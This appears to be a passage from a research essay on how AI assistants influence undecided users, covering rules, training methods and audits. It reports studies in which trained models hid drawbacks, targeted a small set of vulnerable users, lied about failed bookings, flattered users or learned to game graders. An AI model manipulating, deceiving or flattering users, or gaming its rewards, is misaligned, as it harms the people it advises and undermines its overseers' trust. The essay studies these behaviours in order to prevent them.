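When OpenAI announced an earlier version of its Model Spec in February 2025, it wrote that models should empower users to "make their own best decisions". The Model Spec applies this to someone who isn't sure she still likes her boyfriend and asks whether to break up with him. OpenAI's approved reply begins, "Only you can decide what's right for you," and asks what felt different when things started to change. OpenAI rejects a reply that simply tells her to leave. That reply is plainly bad, but the approved one isn't neutral. If query theory is right, asking first about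 what went wrong will bring reasons for leaving to mind more easily than reasons for staying.

The rules for agents suit undecided users better. Before booking a business trip to London, the assistant should list its assumptions, including non-stop flights and a total budget of $4,000, and ask for corrections. If a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, it should suggest archiving them instead, so that the user can still recover them. OpenAI also warns that people may get used to approving everything if an assistant asks them to confirm trivial actions.

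OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. The latest listed update, on 18 August 2026, mainly covered teenagers, false premises and models' limits, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change to the advice on clarifying questions or steering.

Models don't always follow these rules. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested six OpenAI models on 596 short prompts and found that they complied 72% to 89% of the time. The prompts cover the whole Model Spec thinly and leave out agents, so the scores are very weak evidence of how models treat undecided users.

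Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which tells the model to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, is more explicit about influence. Claude may change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and should treat influence it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. Whether someone relies on Claude too much depends partly on whether they would endorse that reliance on reflection. The disclosure test is useful whether or not the user has a preference, but the reflection test is less useful for the man because he might endorse the assistant's help in either city.

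In the European Union, the AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The ban covers systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, if three further conditions hold:

- The technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It leads them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
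- It causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

These conditions make the ban narrow. An assistant that talks the hiker into the wrong boots has probably not caused significant harm. One that tricks the man into resigning may have, but the second condition is hard to apply to him because there may be no fact about what he would otherwise have decided. A court could compare the assistant with an honest one that gave him the same information, though different honest assistants might lead him to different decisions.

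### Eight rules for undecided users

The following rules are a proposal, and nobody has tested them together.

1. Explain an unfamiliar feature before asking about it. Otherwise the user may make up an answer, and the assistant will treat it as a fact about her. The assistant could tell the hiker, "Deep soles grip mud but feel stiff on pavement. Will you be walking through much mud?" A mountaineer who has already mentioned lug depth needs only the question.

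2. Ask for the user's first thoughts before giving a lean on a personal decision. Otherwise the user may simply go along with the assistant, as many analysts in the farming trial did. If a woman asks whether to sell her late father's house, the assistant can ask what she has been inclined to do so far. It should skip this step if she has already said, if she needs urgent help, or if she knows too little about the subject to have any first thoughts.

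3. Announce assumptions that the user might want to change, including anything that a website had already selected. She can't correct a choice she doesn't know about. When the assistant plans the man's second weekend in the new city, it could write, "I've kept to the centre, but you may want to see the suburbs where you'd live." Assumptions that nearly everyone shares can go unmentioned, because a long list would hide the important ones.

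4. Give the best case for each serious option. People tend to repeat the arguments they have heard as their own reasons, so a one-sided case can last well beyond the conversation. An analyst who is about to measure yield per hectare should hear why a competent colleague might measure it per dollar. This rule doesn't protect options that conflict with the user's own goals. If the hiker picks shallow lugs for a muddy hill, the assistant should tell her that she is likely to slip.

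5. Match the effort to what a mistake would cost and how easily the user could notice and undo it. Bootlaces need only a default, but boots for a two-week trek abroad are worth several examples and a practice walk. Small choices deserve more care when they repeat. A setting that wastes one minute per order will cost a company more than 160 hours over ten thousand orders.

6. Say when an answer depends on a value judgment that the user hasn't made. Otherwise she may think that the facts alone led to it. Suppose she asks whether to spend a bonus on a holiday or on her mortgage. The assistant could lean towards the mortgage and add, "I'm assuming you'd give up a good summer to worry less next year." Nobody needs a note like this about pizza toppings.

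7. Treat new preferences as provisional. They may depend on what the assistant happened to show. If the essay writer chooses a restrained tone after comparing three drafts, the assistant should keep to it for that essay but not assume that she wants it for her sister's wedding speech. Firm instructions are different. If a user says never to book flights before nine, the assistant shouldn't keep checking whether he means it.

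8. Once more help is unlikely to change the choice, give an answer or get on with the task. Further questions would only use up the user's time. The assistant should therefore pick a pair for the hiker when she asks it to after comparing three. If the next step is hard to undo, such as sending the man's resignation letter, it should show him the letter and ask once before sending it.

### Would this make assistants slow and evasive?

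The eight rules wouldn't make an assistant hedge or slow down on most requests, such as one for a pair of boots, because the fifth rule lets it use a default whenever little is at stake.

Suppose users make 100 requests without having formed a preference. In 90 of them a mistake costs 10, and in the other ten it costs 40. With the illustrative figures used earlier, these approaches have the following total costs:

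| Approach | Total expected cost |
|---|---|
| Always use the default | 390 |
| Always show examples | 395 |
| Show examples only when a mistake costs 40 | 350 |
| The same, but misjudge a fifth of each group | 367 |

An assistant that shows examples only for high-stakes decisions does better than one that always shows them or one that never does, even if it often misjudges the stakes. Showing examples every time would be slow, and slightly worse for users than never showing them.

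Following several rules at once need not take long either. The assistant could tell the hiker:

> I'd go for the second pair. The deep soles grip mud, though they feel stiff on pavement. If you'll mostly be on dry paths, the first pair is lighter and $20 cheaper. I've assumed medium width, so you may want to check that your toes have room. You can return them within 30 days.

This reply recommends a boot, explains the soles, makes a case for the alternative and announces an assumption, all without asking a question.

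"Evasive" better describes an assistant that tells the man only he can decide and then stops. Under these rules, the assistant gives him a tentative recommendation if he asks for one and states the judgment it depends on. If he doesn't want to share his first thoughts, the assistant should still give its recommendation, because asking for them is a safeguard and shouldn't keep him from getting an answer.

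The rules add a message or two to large decisions, which will irritate some people. An assistant could let them turn off its questions. But someone who asks for short answers hasn't asked the assistant to settle trade-offs for them, and it can name a trade-off in one sentence, such as "The train is easier with children, but flying would save you three hours."

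## Training assistants to follow these rules

A developer could write the eight rules into an assistant's instructions, but models often ignore such instructions, as the models in the CoShop tests did. Training can do more if the reward rises when the assistant helps an undecided user and falls when it steers one. The user's own rating, the obvious choice of reward, doesn't track this difference.

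### Why a rating at the end of the conversation fails

An assistant that plans holidays for undecided travellers might be better at beach holidays than at walking tours. Travellers who want a beach holiday might rate its plans 9 out of 10, while those who want a walking tour rate them 6. If it describes both fairly, half the travellers come to want each kind, and its average rating is 7.5. If it talks up beaches until 90% of them want a beach holiday, its average rises to 8.7, although its plans are no better. Training that rewards high ratings will push it towards talking up beaches, and no traveller will have a reason to complain.

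Ratings work better for a translation than for the traveller's conversation, because a user who asks for a translation wants the same thing before and after the conversation. The assistant helped to form the preference behind the traveller's rating, so that rating is one of the influenceable reward functions that Carroll and colleagues studied.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training can produce such strategies without anyone intending it. The researchers trained small models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Simulated users who went ahead enjoyed it and could rate the assistant's later replies more highly. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many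 more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues accept that this set-up is unrealistic, but its users were undecided, like the man with the job offer.

In another experiment, only 2% of users would reward the model for encouraging them to do something harmful. The model learned to recognise these users from their background details and encouraged them, but behaved properly with everyone else. Filtering the training data helped in some cases and backfired in others. When a second model removed harmful conversations, a booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking.

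These models are now old, but companies have since had similar problems with real users. In late April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Its tests before release looked good, partly because users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.

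Meta trained a model to earn heart emojis from users (Han, Chen and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025). Users give hearts to about 0.1% of messages, often in conversations about recommendations or personal writing, where many preferences are still unformed. When hearts had a small weight in the reward, users gave 9.7% more of them, and when the weight was three times as large, they gave 28% more. Helpfulness scores fell in both cases, and fell further with the larger weight. When training pushed too hard for hearts, the model ended its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

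Simulated ratings are also becoming easier to produce. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained user simulators that rate each reply from 1 to 5 before answering it. Using these ratings as the reward worked about as well as using a separate judge and took less than half the computing power. They limit the simulated user's thoughts to what a real user could notice, which makes the ratings more realistic. But a hiker who has never heard of lugs won't notice that the assistant didn't mention them, so a realistic simulation of her wouldn't lower its rating either.

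### Asking for the rating after the outcome

OpenAI said GPT-4o was sycophantic because the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). One remedy is to ask users to rate a response later, once they know how things turned out.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RLHS* with a chatbot that advised shoppers who couldn't see the products' features. One shopper needed a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer had it. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did. In the alternative training method, a language model simulated what happened after the purchase, and the simulated shopper rated the chatbot only after learning whether the television met her needs. The simulated outcome depends on what she bought, not on what the chatbot said about it, so raising false hopes doesn't improve the chatbot's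 rating.

Liang and colleagues then tested both chatbots on 200 people and scored each purchase by its true value to the shopper. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest cost $400 scored 0.8.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
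|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once people knew the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People could hardly tell the two chatbots apart until they learned the outcome, which is strong evidence against using immediate ratings for advice about facts. The method would also help the hiker, because a simulated walk up a wet hill would reveal a bad recommendation.

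It would help the man with the job offer less. Liang and colleagues assigned participants their requirements and assumed the chatbot couldn't change them. The man might rate a simulated life in either city highly, and the simulation would have to invent whether he made friends.

### Rewarding what happens later in the conversation

Ordinary RLHF scores one reply at a time, so a complete answer tends to beat a useful question. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a reply by what it leads to. A simulated user with a hidden goal, g, continues the conversation for a few turns after the assistant's reply, m. The reward is the average score of the resulting conversations:

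MR(m) = E[R(conversation so far, m, future turns | g)]

The score R adds up how well the final result matches the goal and how engaging a language model judges the conversation to be, then subtracts a penalty for length. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between results and the amount of computation.

In one test, a user asked for a program to split a text file into words. The untrained model added unrequested steps, such as deleting common words like "the". CollabLLM first asked about the details and then wrote a program that passed every test. A judge rating immediate helpfulness scored the untrained model's reply higher because it looked more complete, but the look-ahead reward was much higher for CollabLLM's questions.

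Wu and colleagues had 201 people write documents with CollabLLM or with one of two versions of the model it was built on. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. One participant liked that it made them consider things they had "never thought of". CollabLLM also asked some unnecessary questions. In a separate test, it asked for clarification on 28% of questions that were already clear, compared with about 10% for the model without this training.

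The simulated user's goal is fixed from the start. In the writing task, the goal is a document that resembles an existing article. A fixed goal rewards an assistant for finding unstated preferences, but not for helping someone form them.

### Rewarding the discovery of preferences

DiscoverLLM, by Kim and colleagues, trains assistants on simulated users who can't yet say exactly what they want. The essay writer who couldn't say what tone she wanted is an example from that paper. Each user's possible wants form one or more trees, with vague wants at the top and more specific ones below. A user who wants a poem that "includes an animal" might discover that she wants the animal to be a pet, and then a cat.

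Kim and colleagues built the trees from existing stories, news articles and drawings. A language model listed the specific requirements each work met, made them vaguer in several steps, and arranged the results into trees. Each work had about 27 requirements on average. Crowdworkers judged that 86% of the links in a sample joined requirements about the same aspect of the work.

Let I_t be the set of wants that the user has discovered by turn t, and let N_t be the undiscovered wants directly below them in the trees. If the assistant's reply is r_t, the set grows as follows:

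I_{t+1} = I_t ∪ {v ∈ N_t : φ(r_t, v) = 1}

Here φ equals 1 if the reply shows the user something that satisfies want v or asks about it directly. A user who has discovered "pet" but not "cat" can't answer "What type of pet?", but a draft about a cat will make her realise she wants one.

Related alternatives also help. Each one lowers a hidden threshold by 0.25, starting from a value the program picks at random between 0 and 1. Suppose the threshold for "cat" starts at 0.6. A draft about a dog lowers it to 0.35. If the next reply offers a rabbit and a hamster, they lower it by another 0.5, which is enough to move "cat" from undiscovered to emerging. The user can then hint at what she wants, perhaps by asking for a more independent animal, but she needs more help before she can name it.

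The assistant earns one point for each newly discovered want, minus a penalty for long replies:

reward = |I_{t+1}| − |I_t| − min(λ × max(0, tokens − τ), 1)

A token is a word or part of a word. For most of training, λ was 0.001 and τ was 250, so a reply of 650 tokens that revealed two wants earned 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 points. The penalty never exceeds one point, so a reply that reveals something new never scores below zero.

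Kim and colleagues trained versions of two small models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, in these steps:

1. Two existing models, one of them told to explore, each reply to a simulated user.
2. The program scores both replies and continues the conversation from the better one, for up to five turns.
3. The model in training learns to imitate the winning conversations.
4. It then learns to prefer the winning reply to the losing one at each turn.
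5. One Qwen version also writes its own replies, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

The table shows the share of discoverable wants that the simulated users discovered, leaving out wants that every model revealed and wants that no model revealed. All four models are built on Llama, and the DiscoverLLM version went through steps 3 and 4.

| Model | Stories | News articles | Drawings |
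|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.2% | 49.1% | 45.6% |
| Untrained, with instructions to help users discover what they want | 37.7% | 43.6% | 40.0% |
| CollabLLM | 37.3% | 45.8% | 43.0% |
| DiscoverLLM | 42.4% | 49.0% | 51.6% |

DiscoverLLM beat CollabLLM on all three tasks, but only matched the untrained model on news articles. Kim and colleagues think this is because it varied conventions that news articles have to follow. Discovery didn't always produce a better result. On stories, this version's final drafts met slightly fewer of the users' specific wants than the untrained model's. With Qwen, the fully trained version reached 45.2% on stories, compared with 39.0% for the untrained model with instructions.

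The assistant also had to learn when to stop exploring. The untrained Qwen model offered a single draft or revision at every turn in 91% of the three-turn stretches that Kim and colleagues examined. After training only by imitation, it often offered options or questions three turns in a row. The most successful version alternated more between the two. In one conversation about a corporate fugitive, it wrote a draft, the user said the setting felt wrong, and it offered three different settings. The user picked a cyberpunk one, and the model developed it.

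Kim and colleagues also had 75 people write a story, poem or essay with DiscoverLLM, the untrained Qwen model, or the untrained model with instructions. CollabLLM wasn't part of this study. Among people who used DiscoverLLM, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the one with instructions. With about 25 people per group, the difference between 84% and 80% is one person. Some participants praised DiscoverLLM for anticipating what they wanted, while others found its options overwhelming or "a bit standardised".

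Only four of the 75 conversations contained a real reversal, such as when a writer asked for fantasy and later wanted the story "grounded in reality". Kim and colleagues take this as support for their assumption that people refine what they want without abandoning it. The low count is reasonable evidence about short writing tasks, but it can't show whether the assistant steered anyone, because people who have been steered may be happy to carry on.

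Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users can discover only preferences they are already disposed to have. Steering never works on these users, so training can't penalise it. If the assistant insists that every good poem has a dog in it, the user who would like a cat doesn't come to want a dog. Instead, the dog counts as a near miss and brings her closer to discovering that she wants a cat. CoPref's simulated shoppers are just as hard to mislead.

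### Penalising changes in what people want

Research on recommender systems offers a more direct approach, which is to predict how a system will change people's preferences and penalise the change. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, developed a method with four steps:

1. Collect records of what existing recommenders showed people and what they chose.
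2. Train a model to estimate each person's current tastes from that history, judging it by how well those tastes predict the next choice.
3. Use the model to simulate how tastes would change under a new recommender.
4. Compare those changes with "safe shifts", which the designers trust not to be harmful.

The third step matters most when an assistant is trained to plan ahead. In simulations, users with certain tastes made more predictable choices, which made them easier to engage. A recommender trained for long-term engagement moved most users towards those tastes, and one that considered only the next choice did so less strongly. Training an assistant to look ahead, as CollabLLM does, could therefore make it steer users more strongly if their goals can change and the reward depends on how satisfied they are at the end.

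To measure the change, Carroll and colleagues compare how much the items a person chose appeal to the tastes she has now with how much they would appeal to her safe tastes:

D = Σ E[appeal to current tastes − appeal to safe tastes]

If the hiker now rates her coastal walks 9 but would have rated them 2 under her safe tastes, each walk adds 7 to D.

Carroll and colleagues tried two versions of safe tastes. One was the tastes people started with. The other, which they called natural shifts, was the tastes people would have developed with a recommender that showed items at random. They then trained a recommender to choose items that would appeal to current, initial and natural tastes, weighting each equally.

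| Tastes used to score the chosen items | Trained for engagement only | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Engagement fell by about 30%, but users no longer ended up with choices that their earlier selves would have found worthless. These results were obtained with perfect knowledge of how users change. When Carroll and colleagues had to learn this from records, the penalised recommender still did better, but the learned model overrated the engagement-only recommender, giving it a total score of 7.17 across the three kinds of taste when the true total was 3.36. A developer relying on such a model could badly underestimate how much a system steers people.

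All the users were simulated. The safe shifts are also hard to justify, even in principle. Penalising every departure from initial tastes would discourage an assistant from teaching the hiker about lugs, and Carroll and colleagues agree that nobody wants a system that tries to keep people as they are. Ideally, they would compare the tastes a recommender produces with those people would develop if they could see and consider everything, with random recommendations serving only as a practical substitute for that baseline.

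The substitute works less well for an assistant. The assistant could show the hiker random boots, but random replies would be useless to the man with the job offer. He also has no initial preference between the cities that could serve as a safe preference.

### A proposed training set-up

Without a baseline, a developer can still make some progress by comparing an assistant with itself. The proposed set-up below combines parts of these methods, and its numbers are only illustrative.

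Developers could train assistants with simulated users, some of whom can change their minds. Some users would have settled preferences, which the assistant should follow. Others would have dispositions for the assistant to discover, as in DiscoverLLM. The rest could come to want either option, depending on which they heard about first, how the assistant described the options and how hard it argued. Developers could set the size of these effects using results from experiments on people, such as the 72-point gap in the farming trial. After each conversation, the simulated user would hear the best case for the other option and choose again.

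*Intent Speaks Louder* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user simulator that could help with this training. At each turn, the simulator is told to do one of six things, such as amend a request, correct the assistant or accept its answer. It followed the instruction 87% of the time, but got every turn right in only 58% of longer test conversations. A developer could use it to simulate users who change their minds. Because the simulator makes these changes on instruction, the developer would still need a rule for which of the assistant's remarks change a user's mind.

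An assistant trained with simulated users could exploit influences that the simulator leaves out. If the simulated users respond to arguments but not to omissions, the assistant could learn to steer real users by leaving out information. It might also learn to ask constantly whether users are sure, because some of them will change their answers. Developers could vary the simulators, keep some out of training for later tests, and penalize unnecessary questions.

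**Paired leans.** Two copies of the assistant would serve identical users. One copy would have a hidden instruction to favour taking a job, and the other to favour turning it down. The reward would be

H − |P(job | lean towards job) − P(job | lean against job)|

where P is the share of users who take the job. H is a helpfulness score from 0 to 1 based on mistakes that are bad whichever option the user prefers, such as a missed deadline or a wrong rent figure. Simulated hindsight could reveal those mistakes. Four assistants might score as follows:

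| Assistant | H | Take the job, lean towards | Take the job, lean against | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for its assigned side | 0.90 | 86% | 14% | 0.18 |
| Says only the user can decide | 0.30 | 50% | 50% | 0.30 |
| Gives the best case for both | 0.85 | 58% | 46% | 0.73 |
| Ignores its instruction and always pushes the job | 0.90 | 88% | 88% | 0.90 |

The reward correctly scores the balanced assistant above the persuasive and evasive ones, but it gives the highest score to the last assistant, which steers nearly everyone. This could easily happen, since the agent in the farming trial had strong leanings of its own.

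To catch this, the developer could give a third group of identical users a neutral sheet of facts. If 50% of them take the job, the last assistant's 88% is 38 points too high, and subtracting 0.38 from its score leaves 0.52. The balanced assistant averages 52% across its two leans, so it loses only 0.02 and scores higher, at 0.71. But someone has to write the neutral sheet, so part of the problem of choosing a baseline remains. Using several sheets with the facts in different orders would at least show how much the result depends on the sheet's author.

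An assistant could also improve its helpfulness score by encouraging people to stay where they are, because a man who doesn't move has no new rent to get wrong. The score should therefore also count it as a mistake if he never learned about a good alternative. Similar outcomes don't always mean that the options deserve equal support. Both copies should steer a hiker who walks on muddy paths towards soles with deep lugs, because they suit her goal.

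**Written principles.** A separate model would grade each reply against the eight rules, for example by checking whether the assistant explained lugs before asking about them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separates how often a model uses manipulative tactics from how much it changes what people believe and do. Training could do the same, using the grading model to assess the assistant's conduct and the paired leans to measure its effect.

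An assistant can game written rules by adding phrases that graders like, such as "but you know best", or by making a strong argument for one option and a technically complete but dull one for the other. The grader might pass both arguments, but the paired users would still end up far apart. Developers should have people read the conversations where the grader's verdict and the gap between paired users disagree, because those are the most likely to show how the assistant has learned to steer users while satisfying the rules.

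## Auditing assistants for undue influence

An auditor can use the paired leans from training to test a finished assistant, with people in place of simulated users. That is one of four kinds of audit:

| Audit | What goes in | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | People, and versions of the assistant that differ in lean, order or default | How far each difference moves people's choices | A lean that all the versions share |
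| Scripted users | Prepared messages or simulated conversations | How the assistant behaves | Whether it changes a real person's mind |
| Real transcripts | Conversations from ordinary use | How often a pattern occurs | What users would otherwise have chosen |
| Follow-up | People who have already chosen | Whether the choice lasts, and whether people know where their reasons came from | People who don't reply |

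### Randomising the lean

Suppose two boots would suit the hiker equally well. An auditor randomly gives each shopper an assistant that favours boot A or one that favours boot B. If 60% of the first group buy A and 45% of the second group do, then

gap = P(A | favours A) − P(A | favours B) = 60% − 45% = 15 points

The same subtraction works for a boot that the assistant lists first or selects by default.

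Auditors can find the source of the gap by adding a third group whose assistant favours neither boot. If 58% of that group buy A, favouring A raised A's share by 2 percentage points, while favouring B lowered it by 13. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) uses matched cues in this way to check whether influence is equally strong in both directions and whether it ever backfires, though it tests models' choices rather than people's.

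The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares choosing A. The 7.85 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a real gap and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the two shares lie evenly on either side of 50%, the numbers are:

| Real gap | People per group |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 95 |
| 10 points | 390 |
| 5 points | 1,570 |
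| 2 points | 9,800 |

Detecting a 10-point gap takes about 780 people, but much smaller average gaps can matter. The model that Williams and colleagues trained misbehaved with 2% of its users. An assistant that completely controlled the choices of 2% of shoppers and left the rest alone would produce a 2-point gap. The auditor should therefore also compare particular groups chosen in advance, such as first-time buyers.

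Some gap is normal, because people with no preference between two boots have little reason to resist a suggestion, and an honest argument for one boot should win over a few of them. To find a tolerable level, the auditor could give two more groups plain fact sheets, one listing boot A first and the other listing boot B first. If the order alone produces a gap of 6 points, it would be unreasonable to require a smaller gap from the assistant. The auditor might tolerate a few points more for boots that people can return, and no more than 6 for a decision they can't undo.

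Failing to find a gap doesn't show that it is small. To show that it is below 10 points, the auditor needs a plausible range for the gap that lies entirely below 10, which takes about 1,230 people per group if the real gap is 5 points.

The main weakness of this audit is that it can miss a lean that every version of the assistant shares. As in training, comparing the assistant's users with people who read the fact sheets would reveal such a lean.

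The test conversations should also be as tiring as real ones. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, had 1,648 people make decisions through a chatbot. In some tasks, such as choosing between job offers, one option was sometimes presented as the status quo. Beforehand, some people answered easy yes-or-no questions on topics such as music, while others compared performers whose fees and ratings the chatbot described only by reference to earlier performers. The harder conversation strengthened people's biases in some of the tasks. A two-minute audit could therefore understate how strongly a default affects someone who has been comparing boots for an hour.

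### Testing the assistant on scripted users

Scripted tests are much cheaper because they need no human shoppers. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested 25 models on six behaviours that support people's control over their own lives. GPT-4.1 wrote the users' messages, 500 for each behaviour. Another model, o3, started each reply at ten points and deducted points for specific faults. Three of the behaviours bear on undecided users:

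| Behaviour | The user's message | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | Leaves out something crucial | 24% | Below 10% for 12 older models, 62% to 81% for four of the newest |
| Avoiding value manipulation | States an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, that conflicts with something like money | 42% | Anthropic's models 25%, Meta's 56% |
| Deferring important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision and promises to act on the answer | 39% | xAI's models 18%, Anthropic's 60% |

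Developers have since replaced all these models, which date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date. The scoring also suits users with settled preferences better than those without them. An assistant that asks the hiker how deep she wants her lugs could score well for asking, although she can't answer. The test of value manipulation uses people who already hold a firm but peculiar value. On important decisions, assistants typically hesitated and then recommended something, which loses points even if the recommendation is tentative and explained.

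Sturgeon and colleagues compared o3's scores with those of 468 people, measuring agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The model's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, while a typical person's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. The model is a reasonable substitute for a crowdworker, but people clearly disagree about what counts as respecting someone's agency.

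*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen et al., 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts for dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users, often for profit. It found them in 48% of replies, with rates for individual models ranging from 30% to 61%. Of the six patterns it tested for, the two most relevant here are brand bias, which means favouring the developer's own products, and sneaking, which means changing a text's meaning while summarising or rephrasing it. Brand bias appeared in 29% of the relevant replies and sneaking in 79%. If a user asks for help with a letter to his employer, sneaking could turn "I'm thinking about leaving" into "I've decided to leave".

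These figures are for older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to provoke bad behaviour, so 48% isn't the rate in ordinary use. They also tested the models without the hidden instructions that companies add to their products, and a shop would use those instructions to tell its assistant what to promote.

A more recent test, *AcCoRD*, includes preferences that users form only when the assistant mentions something relevant. A shopper might learn that some running shoes contain carbon-fibre plates when the assistant shows her a pair, and then decide she wants plates in hers. In the shopping tasks, five models scored between 0.09 and 0.30 out of 1 on such preferences, compared with 0.71 to 0.84 on preferences that users had but hadn't stated. Telling the models to think about their uncertainty before each step didn't reliably help. Like CoShop,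 the test can't detect steering, because its developers write the new preferences in advance.

Assistants can also hold people to wants they have dropped. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, took problems with checkable answers and wrote conversations that ended in them. Along the way, the user twice revealed a new detail, twice changed an earlier one and twice switched to a related task. The final request was always the original problem, so the usual answer key still worked. GPT 5.5 did worse on all four kinds of problem:

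| Problems | Correct when stated all at once | Correct after six changes |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 99.0% | 80.5% |
| Database queries | 80% | 71% |
| Web research | 65% | 57% |
| Software repair | 86% | 80% |

Switching tasks generally caused the most trouble. GPT 5.5 got 65% right on database queries with two switches, and 75% when each message restated everything the user currently wanted. An assistant could offer a similar summary itself, which would also let the user correct it. But Tack and colleagues scripted every change, so none of their users changed her mind because of what the assistant said.

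### Classifying real conversations

Real transcripts show how people use an assistant when they aren't following a script. In one pattern that Sharma and colleagues found, users asked "am I doing the right thing" about careers, dating or spending and then accepted the assistant's verdict.

A privacy-conscious audit could work as follows:

1. A program removes names, employers and other identifying details.
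2. A language model labels each conversation, for example by whether the user or the assistant first favoured an option.
3. The auditor sees only totals, and none for very small groups.
4. People label a separate set of conversations, from users who agreed to share them, to check the model's labels.

The check matters most for rare patterns. Suppose an assistant takes over a decision in 100 of 10,000 conversations. The classifier catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900, which is 198. It is right about 98% of all the conversations, yet only 31% of the 288 it flags are real cases, and the apparent rate is nearly three times too high. If the human labels give good estimates of both kinds of error, the auditor can correct the total:

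real rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share caught − false-alarm rate) = (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 1%

A random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain only about ten real cases, so people should also label conversations the classifier has flagged. Users who agree to share their conversations may avoid the most private subjects, which would make the check weakest on decisions like the man's.

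The way an audit labels decisions can also hide influence. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Decisions about how to do a task can still affect its outcome. In the farming trial, decisions about how to measure productivity did much to determine the final recommendation.

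### Asking again later

In a follow-up, the auditor asks people about their choice after a delay, rewords the question, and then gives them new information, such as the best case for the other option. It isn't enough to count how many people stick to their choice, because people can become attached to a choice that someone else talked them into. The auditor should check whether the gap between randomly assigned groups survives:

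| Share choosing boot A | Assistant favoured A | Assistant favoured B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| A month later, reworded question | 66% | 44% | 22 points |
| After the best case for the other boot | 58% | 50% | 8 points |

In this invented example, hearing the other side removed 14 of the gap's original 30 points, so nearly half of the assistant's influence came from giving people only one side of the argument. If the gap had stayed at 30 points, the assistant's influence would have persisted even after time had passed and people had heard a fair case for the other side.

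The auditor can also test whether people know where their reasons came from. A direct way is to list several reasons, ask whether each came from the person, the assistant or somewhere else, and compare the answers with the transcript. Including a few reasons that never came up would show how often people guess. Asking people to explain their choices, as Herdağdelen and colleagues did, isn't enough, because they may not think to mention the assistant.

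Some people drop out of follow-ups, and those who regret a decision may be the least willing to discuss it. Asking people about a decision can also change what they do next. A man who has already moved can't easily act on a new preference, so he may defend the old one.

### Simulated users as substitutes for people

A language model can simulate thousands of shoppers overnight, but it is easier to deal with than most real customers. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. On a 100-point index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The simulators were too cooperative, gave too much information at the start and showed little real uncertainty. When the assistant made a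 mistake, they tended to change course without complaining. They also rated conversations too favourably. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people.

Even this comparison makes simulators of undecided users look better than they are, because the people in it were playing customers with goals that the researchers had given them. A simulator doesn't become undecided just because its instructions leave out a preference. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) includes a baseline that gives the simulator only the statement "No specific user preference information is provided". With no other information, a model may choose according to its own biases.

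Errors from simulated users can be as large as the effects an auditor is looking for. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. Simulators were also worse substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American English. Using the same simulator in both groups of a randomised audit should cancel some of this error, but only if the simulator responds to an assistant's lean about as strongly as people do.

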